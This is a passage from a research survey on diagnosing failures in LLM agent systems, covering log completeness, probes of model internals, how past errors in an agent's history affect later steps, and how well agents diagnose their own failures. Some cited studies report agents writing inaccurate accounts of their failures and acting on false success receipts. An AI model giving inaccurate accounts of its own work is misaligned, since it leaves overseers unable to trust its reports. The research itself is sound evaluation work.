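Even a long log may lack the evidence needed to find the mistake. An incomplete record and a weak method can produce the same low score, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for auditing agents before, during and after a run. To tell which is responsible, researchers have to keep the method fixed and change the record.

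Chen and colleagues did this with TraceElephant, which stores the full input to every model call, along with metadata about the task and the agents' configuration. Many other logs, including those in Who&When, contain what each agent wrote but omit what it was given to read. The table shows how removing these parts from TraceElephant affected two judges. One used the all-at-once prompt, and the other was a searching judge, an agent that looks up parts of the log as needed. Both knew the correct answer to the task.

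| Log | All-at-once, right agent (%) | All-at-once, right step (%) | Searching, right agent (%) | Searching, right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 62 | 28 | 66 | 30 |
| Without metadata | 55 | 21 | 57 | 23 |
| Without inputs | 54 | 18 | 56 | 19 |
| Without either | 51 | 16 | 54 | 17 |

The complete log, which includes each agent's inputs, raised the searching judge's accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 17% to 30%, and at identifying the faulty agent from 54% to 66%. The inputs help more with finding the step because they show what an agent knew when it acted. For example, an answer may leave out a web agent's finding because the finding never reached the agent writing the answer, or because that agent ignored it. The handover is at fault in the first case and the writer in the second, but a log of outputs alone can look the same in both.

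Chen and colleagues also examined the 184 runs in Who&When and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. Missing evidence therefore accounts for some of the low scores on that benchmark. But even with the complete TraceElephant logs, the searching judge was wrong about the step in 70% of cases, and letting it rerun parts of the task raised its accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

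Finding the cause of a failure is harder for a planner that delegates work, because it may see only what the other agents report back. A planner in a single-agent system has at least received its own inputs, although compaction may have removed some of them.

When a log doesn't contain enough evidence to identify the cause of a failure, the right answer is that the cause is unknown. Zhu and Pu gave models pairs of identical logs from runs with different origins and told them to say so when the evidence was insufficient. With the more detailed of these logs, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Asking the models to rule out other origins before answering reduced the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but had no effect on the other two.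 It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to name an origin more often when the evidence was sufficient, in 34.0% of cases instead of 24.3%.

### What models represent and what they answer

A judge may also fail to use information it has already extracted from the log. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each Who&When log through a model and recorded the model's internal activations at the end of every step. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to separate the labeled mistakes from the other steps. On new logs, they took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

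The probes identified the marked step much more often than the models' own answers did. On the short CaptainAgent runs, the probes found it in 36.5 to 47.6% of cases, depending on the model, while the best of three prompts for each model found it in 11.1 to 23.8%. On the longer Magentic-One runs, the ranges were 17.9 to 28.6% for the probes and 3.6 to 17.9% for the prompts. For Qwen 7B, the largest model, the probe found 47.6% of the marked steps in the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt.

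Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but the probes alone don't justify such a strong description. Unlike the prompted models, the probes learned from labeled examples, so they could also have picked up where annotators tend to place mistakes. Because these models process text from left to right, the activations at a step also contain nothing about what happened afterwards. A probe can therefore recognize a step that looks suspicious at the time, but it can't check whether the agent later repaired the error. That would be a serious limitation on runs of 150 steps with many repaired mistakes.

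A second experiment gives better evidence that the models could use some of this information. Zheng and colleagues identified attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, that tended to focus on the mistaken step. They took the step these heads focused on and strengthened it in other heads that influence the model's answer. This intervention, called grafting, needs labels to select the heads but not to analyze a new log. It beat the best prompt for all seven models on both groups of runs. For Qwen 7B on the CaptainAgent runs, it raised step accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2%.

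Judging by the reported percentages, the test sets contain only 63 CaptainAgent runs and 28 Magentic-One runs, so one Magentic-One run changes a score by 3.6 points. It is also unclear whether larger models have the same gap, because Zheng and colleagues had no access to the activations of the commercial models they tested. When asked directly, those models found the marked step in 43 to 52% of the CaptainAgent runs and 25 to 39% of the Magentic-One runs, about as well as the small models' probes or better.

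## How errors in the record affect later decisions

A planner chooses each action based on a record that still contains its past errors. Several experiments since 2025 have found that earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, so removing them from the record may help. However, a November 2026 study found that rewriting a mistake as a success makes agents do worse when the mistake's effects are still in the world.

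### The constant-error baseline

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. To find the length H at which its success rate has fallen to s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it gives about 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in step accuracy matter a lot on long tasks. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete.

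Neither assumption holds well for real agents. In *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), agents that browsed the web or used desktop applications repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors studied (52%) without outside help. An agent that can repair its own errors will finish more long tasks than pᵗ predicts from its error rate.

It is harder to tell whether the error rate stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate as a simple model of data from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a new analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that every model's failure rate fell as the task went on.

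*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish whether the failure rate changes during a task, because the curve mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of error per step and half have 10%, and neither rate ever changes. Average success is 63% at 10 steps, 47% at 20 and 39% at 30. Going from 10 to 20 steps loses a quarter of the successes, while going from 20 to 30 loses only a sixth, so the failure rate seems to fall. Zhao finds some signs in METR's repeated runs that failure rates rise within a task, but they depend on assumptions that the data can't verify. Scoring a single task step by step is a better test.

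### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed such a task to be as easy as possible. The model gets a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it receives one word and must add that word's number to a running total and report the result. If *alarm* is 88 and *coach* is −31, the correct total after both is 57. The task requires no planning and no knowledge outside the dictionary, so any mistakes are in execution.

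In the main tests, the models answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would not reach that point until turn 69. A model with constant accuracy would reach it by turn 15 only if it got about 95.5% of steps right, including the first.

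The accuracy of individual turns fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore doesn't by itself make later turns count as errors, so the decline must come from new mistakes.

A longer context might cause the decline by itself, whatever the context contains. Or the model might make more errors because it can see its own earlier errors, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate these explanations, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlled what share of them were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. Write A₁ for accuracy at the first turn and A₁₀₀(e) for accuracy at turn 100 when a share e of the earlier answers is wrong. Then

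- A₁ − A₁₀₀(0) is the effect of length, because the history contains no errors;
- A₁₀₀(0) − A₁₀₀(e) is the effect of the errors, because both histories are equally long.

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the history contained no errors, and that it fell further as the share of injected errors rose.

Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was free of errors, but they still got worse as the injected error rate increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this effect, called self-conditioning, comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a record full of errors with more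 errors, and larger models are better at finding that continuation.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), a study of long written answers, also found separate effects of length and earlier mistakes. In tests that varied how much of the earlier text was correct, adding errors hurt more than removing them helped.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning affects planners, whose work is very different from keeping a running sum. Sinha and colleagues read existing annotations of failed agent runs and judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, because the agent kept repeating a mistake or built its later plans on one. This is weak evidence, since an agent can repeat a bad search for many reasons, such as lacking a better one, and nobody varied the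 errors in these histories to see whether the outcome changed.

### What thinking changes

Self-conditioning disappeared in models trained to reason before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models' behavior away from continuing the text and toward getting the task right. They also suggest that it may help to drop the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, as their setup does, because the model then reasons about each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected didn't refer back to earlier answers.

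Prompting a model to think step by step didn't remove the effect, and neither did telling it to check its previous total at every turn. The checks helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the checks and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in them.

Thinking doesn't protect models in every setting, however. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two failed attempts at it, and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. Across eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, performance typically dropped by 10 to 20%. On puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24, Qwen3-32B solved 78% without a failed attempt in its context and 43% with one. Its new solutions were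 also more similar in structure to the failed attempt. Most models did much worse on most tasks even when the prompt stated that the attempt was wrong.

The effect was smaller in frontier models. On hard problems from the American AIME mathematics competition, one failed attempt lowered GPT-5's score by less than a point on the 2024 set and about six points on the 2025 set. These sets have only 10 and 13 problems, so the difference between the years may be due to chance.

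Qwen3 thinking models ignored their earlier errors in one study, but failed attempts badly hurt their performance in the other. This is probably because the running sum let a model handle each turn with little attention to its old answers, while Cheng and colleagues required it to study the failed attempt. A planner looking for its own mistake also has to study its record, so its situation seems closer to the task Cheng and colleagues used.

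### Showing the model less of its history

If old errors cause new ones, one remedy is to hide them from the model. Sinha and colleagues tried this on Gemma3 12B with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. The smaller the window, the longer the model kept the running sum correct.

This works because the task has no long-range dependencies. The latest total already contains everything the model needs from the earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues warn that a fixed window suits only such tasks. In the travel run, a 50-step window would have hidden the ambiguous search result long before the final itinerary, while the agents' repeated budget calculations carried the wrong total forward.

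Agents that act in an environment show a similar trade-off. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared a full history with a window of six rounds in eight environments, including ALFWorld and several games. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the full history and 64.9 with the window. GPT-4o-mini's averages were close, at 64.6 with the full history and 66.0 with the window, but on ALFWorld it scored 62.0 with the full history and 52.5 with the window.

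Wan and colleagues attribute the harm to imitation. As the history grew, the models paid more attention to their own previous responses, especially to the words at the same position in those responses. Such imitation would make an agent repeat its earlier actions whether or not they were mistakes, so these results, unlike those from the injected histories, don't isolate the effect of errors. The models are also small or old by current standards.

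### Inherited errors and added text

A follow-up from October 2026 separates making a new error from carrying an old one forward. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 short records. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code and a token, add two numbers, and identify whether the code had appeared before. The model's answers stayed in its history.

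With nothing else in the prompt, the counter made no errors in 20 runs (8,000 steps in total). Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the counter failed at some point in all 20 runs, as it did in all 20 on a different machine. The added text had a far smaller effect, possibly none, on copying codes and adding numbers. Extra text can therefore damage a value that the model carries from step to step while leaving its handling of the current input mostly intact.

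In another test, Serval changed one counter value in the model's history to ten more than the correct value. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. The scoring rule of the running-sum experiment would count these later steps as correct, since each adds one to the previous value. This differs from self-conditioning, in which errors lead to new errors, because here a single error persisted as the model kept using its result. The room price error in the travel run persisted in the same way, as later agents did correct arithmetic on the wrong price.

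When the program repeated the true count before every record, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs. In 200-step runs with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with nothing added, in 19 with neutral filler as long as the reminder, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the correct count and four recovered but later made another error.

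Serval points out that the reminder came from a program that always had the right answer, and a deployed agent may not have such a program. The counter is also much simpler than the running sum, where the model must look up and add a new number every time. This probably explains why the model kept the count perfectly without added text, while larger models in the same family soon lost the running sum.

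### Deleting or rewriting the error

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, at the point where a tool call has just failed. When the models chose among four candidate calls, their probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the context.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not indicate success or failure. The models still showed 83% of the effect, so they were mostly copying the wording of the call, and the error message had little influence. But deleting the failed call and trying again produced the most repetition of any method Gumaan tested, because it returned the model to the context that had led to the mistake. A model that always picks its most likely output will make the same choice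 again in that context. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

In the Salesforce study *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models and let them continue the task. They saved agents partway through a job, along with the exact state of the environment, then edited the record or the environment and had another model, the receiver, take over. Restoring each saved state exactly let them compare several edits from the same starting point.

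Their first design used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills empty squares in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right meal or venue for each. The researchers took 319 saved states in which an agent had entered a wrong value, left that value in the environment, and gave the receivers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, four versions of the record. They measured recovery, the share of the next three outstanding squares that held the correct value when the receiver stopped. Squares with wrong values counted as outstanding.

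| Record shown to the receiver | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|
| Original, with the wrong entry visible | 50.13 |
| Wrong entry rewritten as a completed action with the correct value | 43.70 |
| Original plus a note naming the error and giving the correct value | 65.78 |
| Original plus an uninformative note of the same length | 50.57 |

Recovery was 65.78% with the truthful note and 50.57% with the uninformative one, a difference of 15.21 percentage points. Rewriting the record lowered recovery from 50.13% to 43.70%, a drop of 6.43 points. The two effects therefore differ by 21.64 points. Pakhomov and colleagues report 15.20 points for the note's effect and 21.63 for the gap between the effects; the discrepancies come from rounding.

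The rewrite and the note both show the receiver the correct value. If the receiver only copied values from its context, the rewrite should have helped, but performance fell by 6.43 points. One explanation is that the receiver uses the record to tell which squares remain and doesn't return to one marked as done. This can't explain the whole loss, because 4.13 of those points came from squares the rewrite didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism for that part. The note's benefit was more local, with 11.57 of its 15.20 points coming from the square it named.

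In a separate set of runs, the note identified the wrong action and the wrong value but gave no replacement. It raised recovery by only 1.6 points compared with an uninformative note, an effect the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. A note that gave only the correct value, without explaining the error, raised recovery by 11.7 points over the original record. This is discouraging for failure attribution because, at least on this task, telling a planner exactly where it went wrong helped little unless it was also told what to do instead.

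### The same receipt in two different worlds

In the second design, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the environment as well as the record. They used AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests in simulated everyday applications. They froze 65 tasks just after the agent had successfully written something to a database, such as a draft email. In the record, they either kept the original receipt for that write or replaced it with an error message stating that the operation had failed and no data had changed. Independently, they restored the database to its state before or after the write. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed.

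| Receipt in the record | Write absent from the database (%) | Write present in the database (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.46 | 48.85 |
| Failure | 45.38 | 38.46 |

When the write was absent, the success receipt lowered the completion rate from 45.38% to 28.46%, a drop of 16.92 points. When the write was present, the receipt raised the rate from 38.46% to 48.85%, a gain of 10.39 points (10.38 before rounding). The receipt's effect therefore differed by 27.31 points between the two conditions (28 if the rates are first rounded to whole percentages).

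Judging by the receivers' behavior, a receipt that wrongly reports success may leave the missing work undone, although in about half of these runs the receiver sent the request again anyway. If a receipt wrongly reports failure, the receiver may do the work twice. On tasks where the write had added a new entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added a duplicate in 51% of runs with the false failure receipt, compared with 4% when the receipt correctly reported success. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5.5, which added duplicates in 19% and 11% of runs, respectively.

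Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the AppWorld test with six more models. For seven of the eight models, the success receipt helped more, or hurt less, when the write was really there, at the usual 95% confidence level. Six models met the stricter 97.5% level that the researchers had chosen in advance. GPT-4o-mini showed no clear difference and often sent the request again regardless of what was in the receipt.

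The researchers created the mismatch in AppWorld, where all 72 successful writes in the source runs had taken effect. On AgentCE-Bench, the problem also arose naturally. Agents declared 1,074 of the source runs finished, and in 393 of these (37%) the grid contained a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set. Such a receipt, like the confirmation of the stored room price in the travel run, shows only what the agent entered.

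### How far the Salesforce results can be trusted

The two edits compared on AgentCE-Bench differed in more than truthfulness, so the comparison can't isolate its effect, as Pakhomov and colleagues acknowledge. The truthful note came in a user message at the end of the record, while the false rewrite changed one of the agent's own earlier calls. They also differed in whether the original mistake stayed visible and whether work appeared to remain. Models may catch an error more readily when it seems to come from someone else, which alone would favor the note. Testing a false note and a truthful change to the original call would help separate these factors, but the researchers tested neither. The note also requires a verified correct value, which a real system may not have.

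On AppWorld, the two receipts differed in content as well as truth, because only the failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed. This difference could explain some of the duplicate entries. Every run also began with a handover to a fresh code interpreter, so there was no uninterrupted run for comparison.

The step limit is a smaller worry, because the gap on AgentCE-Bench was already 26 points after six steps, when almost all runs were still going. Some of the gap might still reflect unfinished work, since 80% of the runs with the rewritten record used all 24 steps, compared with 60% of those with the truthful note.

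Other factors also limit how far the results generalize. The main AgentCE-Bench comparison used only two receivers, and both continued runs begun by other models. The researchers chose the saved states and wrote the edits themselves. They changed one call or receipt at a time, whereas compaction rewrites large parts of a history. They also had to replace two planned analyses with new code, and they did not finish one additional control experiment.

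A further experiment makes the title's claim less certain. It used the same 319 grid states but also corrected the wrong value in the environment, so that the rewritten record matched the grid. If the mismatch alone caused the harm, the rewrite should then have stopped hurting performance. For Claude Sonnet 5 it did, as far as the data can show. But GPT-5.5 still lost 5.5 points from the rewrite, about as much as before, and a third receiver, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost 7.5 points. For these two models, the rewrite itself seems to do harm even when it is accurate. The evidence that the effect depends on the environment therefore comes mainly from AppWorld.

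### Why both findings can hold

In the running-sum task, the state of the task exists only in the conversation. When Sinha and colleagues replaced wrong totals with right ones, they corrected the record and the state together, so the model had nothing left to repair. An agent that edits files or databases also changes state outside the conversation, and correcting its record does not correct those files or databases.

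A recorded mistake then affects the planner both as an example the model may imitate and as evidence about the current state of the world. Removing the mistake takes away both. In the running sum, the evidence is useless once the total is correct, so removing the mistake can only help. When a database still lacks an email draft, the planner needs the evidence to detect that there is work to do. This explanation fits both sets of results, but no experiment described here measures the two effects in the same task. Sinha and colleagues varied the share of errors across a hundred turns, while Pakhomov and colleagues edited a single step.

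It would also explain why reasoning may keep a model from continuing a pattern of bad answers but not help with a false receipt. A model that reasons perfectly from a false receipt will still reach the wrong conclusion unless it checks the database. On AppWorld, the false success receipt cut GPT-5.5's completion rate from 67% to 41% even with medium reasoning.

The interventions that worked best in these experiments kept the useful information and made the model less likely to follow the old mistake. Gumaan's short description kept the diagnosis but omitted the wording of the failed call. Serval's reminder and the truthful note in the Salesforce study left the mistake in the record but supplied the correct value from outside the model.

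In the travel run, someone could tidy the transcript by changing the lodging agent's note to "$634 for 2 nights". The blackboard would still hold $317, and the planner's allocation for food and activities would still assume that $172 was left. A later agent reading the edited transcript would have no reason to check either figure. Someone could instead add a message saying that the stored lodging total is wrong, the correct figure is $634 and the budget needs redoing. This would make the record longer and messier, but it would direct the planner to the entries that still need fixing.

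## When the planner diagnoses its own failure

In the Salesforce study, researchers who already knew the correct value wrote the notes that helped agents recover. Reflexion has the agent write its own note after each failed trial, which assumes that the agent can explain what went wrong. Several studies have compared such explanations with the actual failures. Models nearly always notice that a run could be improved, but in the largest study they correctly located and explained the failure in fewer than 30% of cases. Self-diagnosis has worked much better on puzzles with complete written rules and as a training signal averaged over thousands of runs.

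### Finding an error and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested a model's ability to find mistakes separately from its ability to correct them, which earlier work had measured together. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first logical mistake in each, if there was one. GPT-4, the best model they tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in 52.87% of cases. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on the same question. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was and let it redo the reasoning from there, it fixed many wrong answers and spoiled few right ones.

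These models are old and the chains were short, mostly five to twelve steps, but the result still explains why so much later work concentrates on finding the error. For agents, though, knowing the location may not be enough. In the Salesforce study, a note that identified the error but gave no correct value hardly helped. An agent may have to look for the information it needs to make the repair, whereas in a word-sorting puzzle that information is already in the prompt. A useful self-diagnosis therefore has to include what to do differently, and to work that out the agent usually needs to know the right cause.

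### Reflections about the wrong object

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) checked what Reflexion agents had written about their failures. They used existing logs of GPT-3.5 on 134 ALFWorld tasks, with up to 15 trials per task. In 50 of the tasks, the agent failed at least once and so wrote at least one reflection.

Their first measure is how often the agent repeats itself. If the reflections on a task are r₀, r₁, …, rₙ, the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR) is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one:

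RRR = |{rᵢ : i ≥ 1 and sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some j < i}| / n

Here, sim compares two texts character by character and equals 1 when they are identical. Dixit and colleagues call an environment frozen when its RRR is at least 0.5. "Frozen" refers to the agent's memory, since the simulator works normally.

Sixteen of the 50 environments were frozen. They took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for the others. The correlation between RRR and the number of trials was 0.81. Some of this correlation comes from how RRR is measured, because an agent that succeeds after a single reflection has had no chance to repeat itself.

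The second measure is whether a reflection mentions the task's object. Across the 16 frozen environments, none of the 121 reflections did. In one environment, the task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation. The agent stores a false account of the task and keeps acting on it, even though every new trial begins with the correct instructions.

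To test whether the stored reflections caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments and wiped the memory before each of up to ten trials. The agent solved two of them on the first trial, both about examining an object under a lamp. With memory, these had taken 7 and 8 trials, so the reflections seem to have done harm there. The agent failed the other 14 without memory too, and Dixit and colleagues conclude that it could not solve these tasks with or without the reflections.

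That conclusion seems to conflict with their results. They report that the original agent solved none of the 16 environments, but also list 2 to 14 trials-to-solve for each. These numbers add up to 121, the number of reflections, so they probably count the failed trials before a success. If so, the original agent solved ten of the 14 supposedly impossible tasks within ten trials with its memory in place, and wiping the memory may have hurt its performance.

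The count of 0 in 121 may also be unreliable, since it would be strange for an agent to eventually solve these tasks if every reflection named some other object. Mismatched numbering between the logs and the task files would produce the same count. A fresh GPT-3.5 run with ordinary reflections would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### Replacing the agent's account with parsed signals

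Dixit and colleagues then moved part of the diagnosis from the agent to a small program, which searches the trajectory for actions that returned "Nothing happens" and identical actions repeated in a loop. The program adds these to the reflection prompt, along with the task and an instruction not to invent its own interpretation. The model only has to explain the listed failures and write a new plan.

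With these parsed signals, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 environments, one more than with no memory, and that difference could easily be luck. In the additional environment, the parsed failure broke the agent's fixation on one location, and the agent found another lamp.

The rise from 0% to 86% also overstates how much the diagnoses improved. The task appears at the top of the new prompt, so the agent can name the right object with little understanding and still get the cause wrong. A safer reading is probably that a program can stop the agent from repeating itself without making it much better at the task.

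A somewhat newer model, GPT-4o-mini, no longer named the wrong object, and with ordinary reflections, all 142 of its accounts mentioned the right one. But it solved only 2 of the 16 environments, and its RRR was still 0.53. It also made errors that GPT-3.5 hadn't. In one environment, text from its reflections leaked into its actions for nine trials in a row, and the simulator rejected every step. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how common these problems are in current models.

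Dixit and colleagues blame the feedback more than the model. A bare pass or fail doesn't tell the agent why it failed, so it writes a plausible explanation. On WebShop, where the feedback is also just an outcome, 56% of the frozen reflections reported a symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without saying which requirement the item violated. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with unit tests, only 4 of 23 problems were frozen, compared with 55 of 67 on WebShop. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. When the researchers added the failing test and its error message to the reflection prompt for the four frozen programming problems, the agent solved two of them, the same number as before, gaining one and losing another.

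### Noticing, locating and explaining

The wrong-object measure detects only one kind of bad reflection. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested reflections more directly, using 1,821 recorded runs from six kinds of task, including text games, household tasks, shopping and travel planning. Two language models labeled the failures in each run, and a human expert resolved their disagreements about the errors that mattered most to the outcome. Each label gives a range of steps, a type of failure and a one-sentence cause.

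Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 then answered three questions about each run. The first was whether the agent's performance left room for improvement. Qwen3-32B answered correctly 94.9% of the time and GPT-4.1 94.1%, but Huang and colleagues had selected the runs for their failures, so a model that always answered yes would presumably also do well. The second question was where the failure happened. An answer passed if the steps shared by its range and the labeled range made up at least 60% of all the steps covered by the two ranges. The third was what went wrong. Each model got all three right in fewer than 30% of runs. Even when the researchers supplied the correct range of steps, Qwen3-32B named the right type of failure in 45% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 56%.

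Huang and colleagues also tested whether a correct reflection helps an agent avoid the same kind of failure. They gave the agent a recorded failure to learn from, sometimes followed by unrelated runs. They then had it continue a run that they had cut off just before a similar mistake. The table shows how often the agent avoided the mistake, for failures that consist of one wrong action.

| What the model got right about the earlier failure | Number of cases | Avoided, when right (%) | Avoided, otherwise (%) |
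|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,302 | 38.5 | 25.0 |
| Detection and location | 745 | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| Detection, location and cause | 363 | 48.5 | 37.3 |

The agent avoided the mistake more often when the model identified both its location and its cause correctly (48.5%, compared with 37.3% otherwise). But it avoided the mistake less often when the model got the location right (34.6%, compared with 39.6% when the location was wrong). The 745 cases with the right location include 363 in which the cause was also right, which raises the average. In the other 382, where the location was right but the cause was wrong, the agent avoided the mistake only about 21% of the time, roughly half the rate for cases where the model missed the location.

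Huang and colleagues suggest that a correct location without a correct explanation gives the agent nothing to act on and may mislead it. This is plausible, since an agent that finds the right step but learns the wrong lesson from it has a specific reason to do the wrong thing, and is confident in it. But the figures are only correlations. Some mistakes may be easy to locate but hard to explain and hard to avoid, whatever the agent writes about them. The automatic check for whether the agent avoided a mistake is also only 81.8% accurate.

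With Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, Reflexion avoided the repeated failure in 16.1% of cases, only slightly more than the 15.4% for the same agent with no memory of earlier runs. On the shopping tasks it did worse than the agent without memory, at 53.7% compared with 57.8%. MemRL, which stores past runs and learns which are worth retrieving, reached 28.5% on ALFWorld. At least on these tasks, well-chosen records of past runs helped the agent more than its own explanations of them.

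### Newer models

*EvoGroup* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures for models newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, which are both from 2025. Its agent answers questions about long group conversations and revises its own tools and instructions between rounds. When the agent's confidence in an answer is 0.5 or lower, it has to explain what made it uncertain before it learns whether the answer was right. A second agent, running on the same model, later reads the trajectory and writes its own diagnosis.

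The two accounts agreed on where the problem lay in 84.0% of cases for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.4% for GPT-5.5. They agreed on the cause in 49.2% and 62.0%, respectively. The evidence in the trajectory supported the agent's own explanation in only 7.1% and 16.8%.

The drop from location to cause resembles the pattern in BenchTrace, but the two sets of figures measure different things. Xu and colleagues compared the agent with another instance of the same model, which may share its mistakes, so the 84.0% measures agreement and is only weak evidence of accuracy. They counted agreement on the problematic region of a trajectory, which is far easier than naming one step out of 150. They also asked for explanations only when the agent already had doubts. The lodging agent in the travel run would not have been asked to explain its room price if it was confident in it.

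### The same error under another role

One possible reason for poor self-diagnosis is that models treat their own text differently from other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's own turn already contains the answer 3. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. The model then continues from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

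1 − P(correct answer | error in the model's turn) / P(correct answer | error in the user's message).

For example, if a model recovers from 80% of the errors in user messages and 28% of the errors in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%.

Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5% on problems ranging from trivial arithmetic to competition mathematics. These models often had the knowledge to fix an error but didn't use it when the error was in their own turn. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

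Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the usual sets of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer examples without mistakes. Data for training reasoning models is full of such words. After fine-tuning on just 5,306 reasoning examples, one small model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Models with full reasoning training had almost no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own turn.

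The 64.5% figure describes errors that Tsui selected and inserted, so it isn't an estimate of how often models miss their own mistakes. The effect was much smaller on natural errors, which models had made and left uncorrected. When these errors were presented in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they didn't know enough to correct the rest. Moving an error to the user's message also makes the model start a new turn instead of continuing an old one, so Tsui attributes the effect to conversational role in general and doesn't claim that models recognize their own writing.

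### Relabeling an agent's own thought

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on agents. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's private reasoning and let it continue for two turns. They kept only the tasks in which the agent didn't object, then asked it to audit its work. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the agent's reasoning, while in the other versions an exact copy also appeared as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in a memory block. A language-model judge decided whether the agent explicitly rejected the claim.

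The best of these labels raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, each tested on 30 problems. On ordering puzzles, for example, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim in the baseline but rejected it 93.3% of the time when it came from the user.

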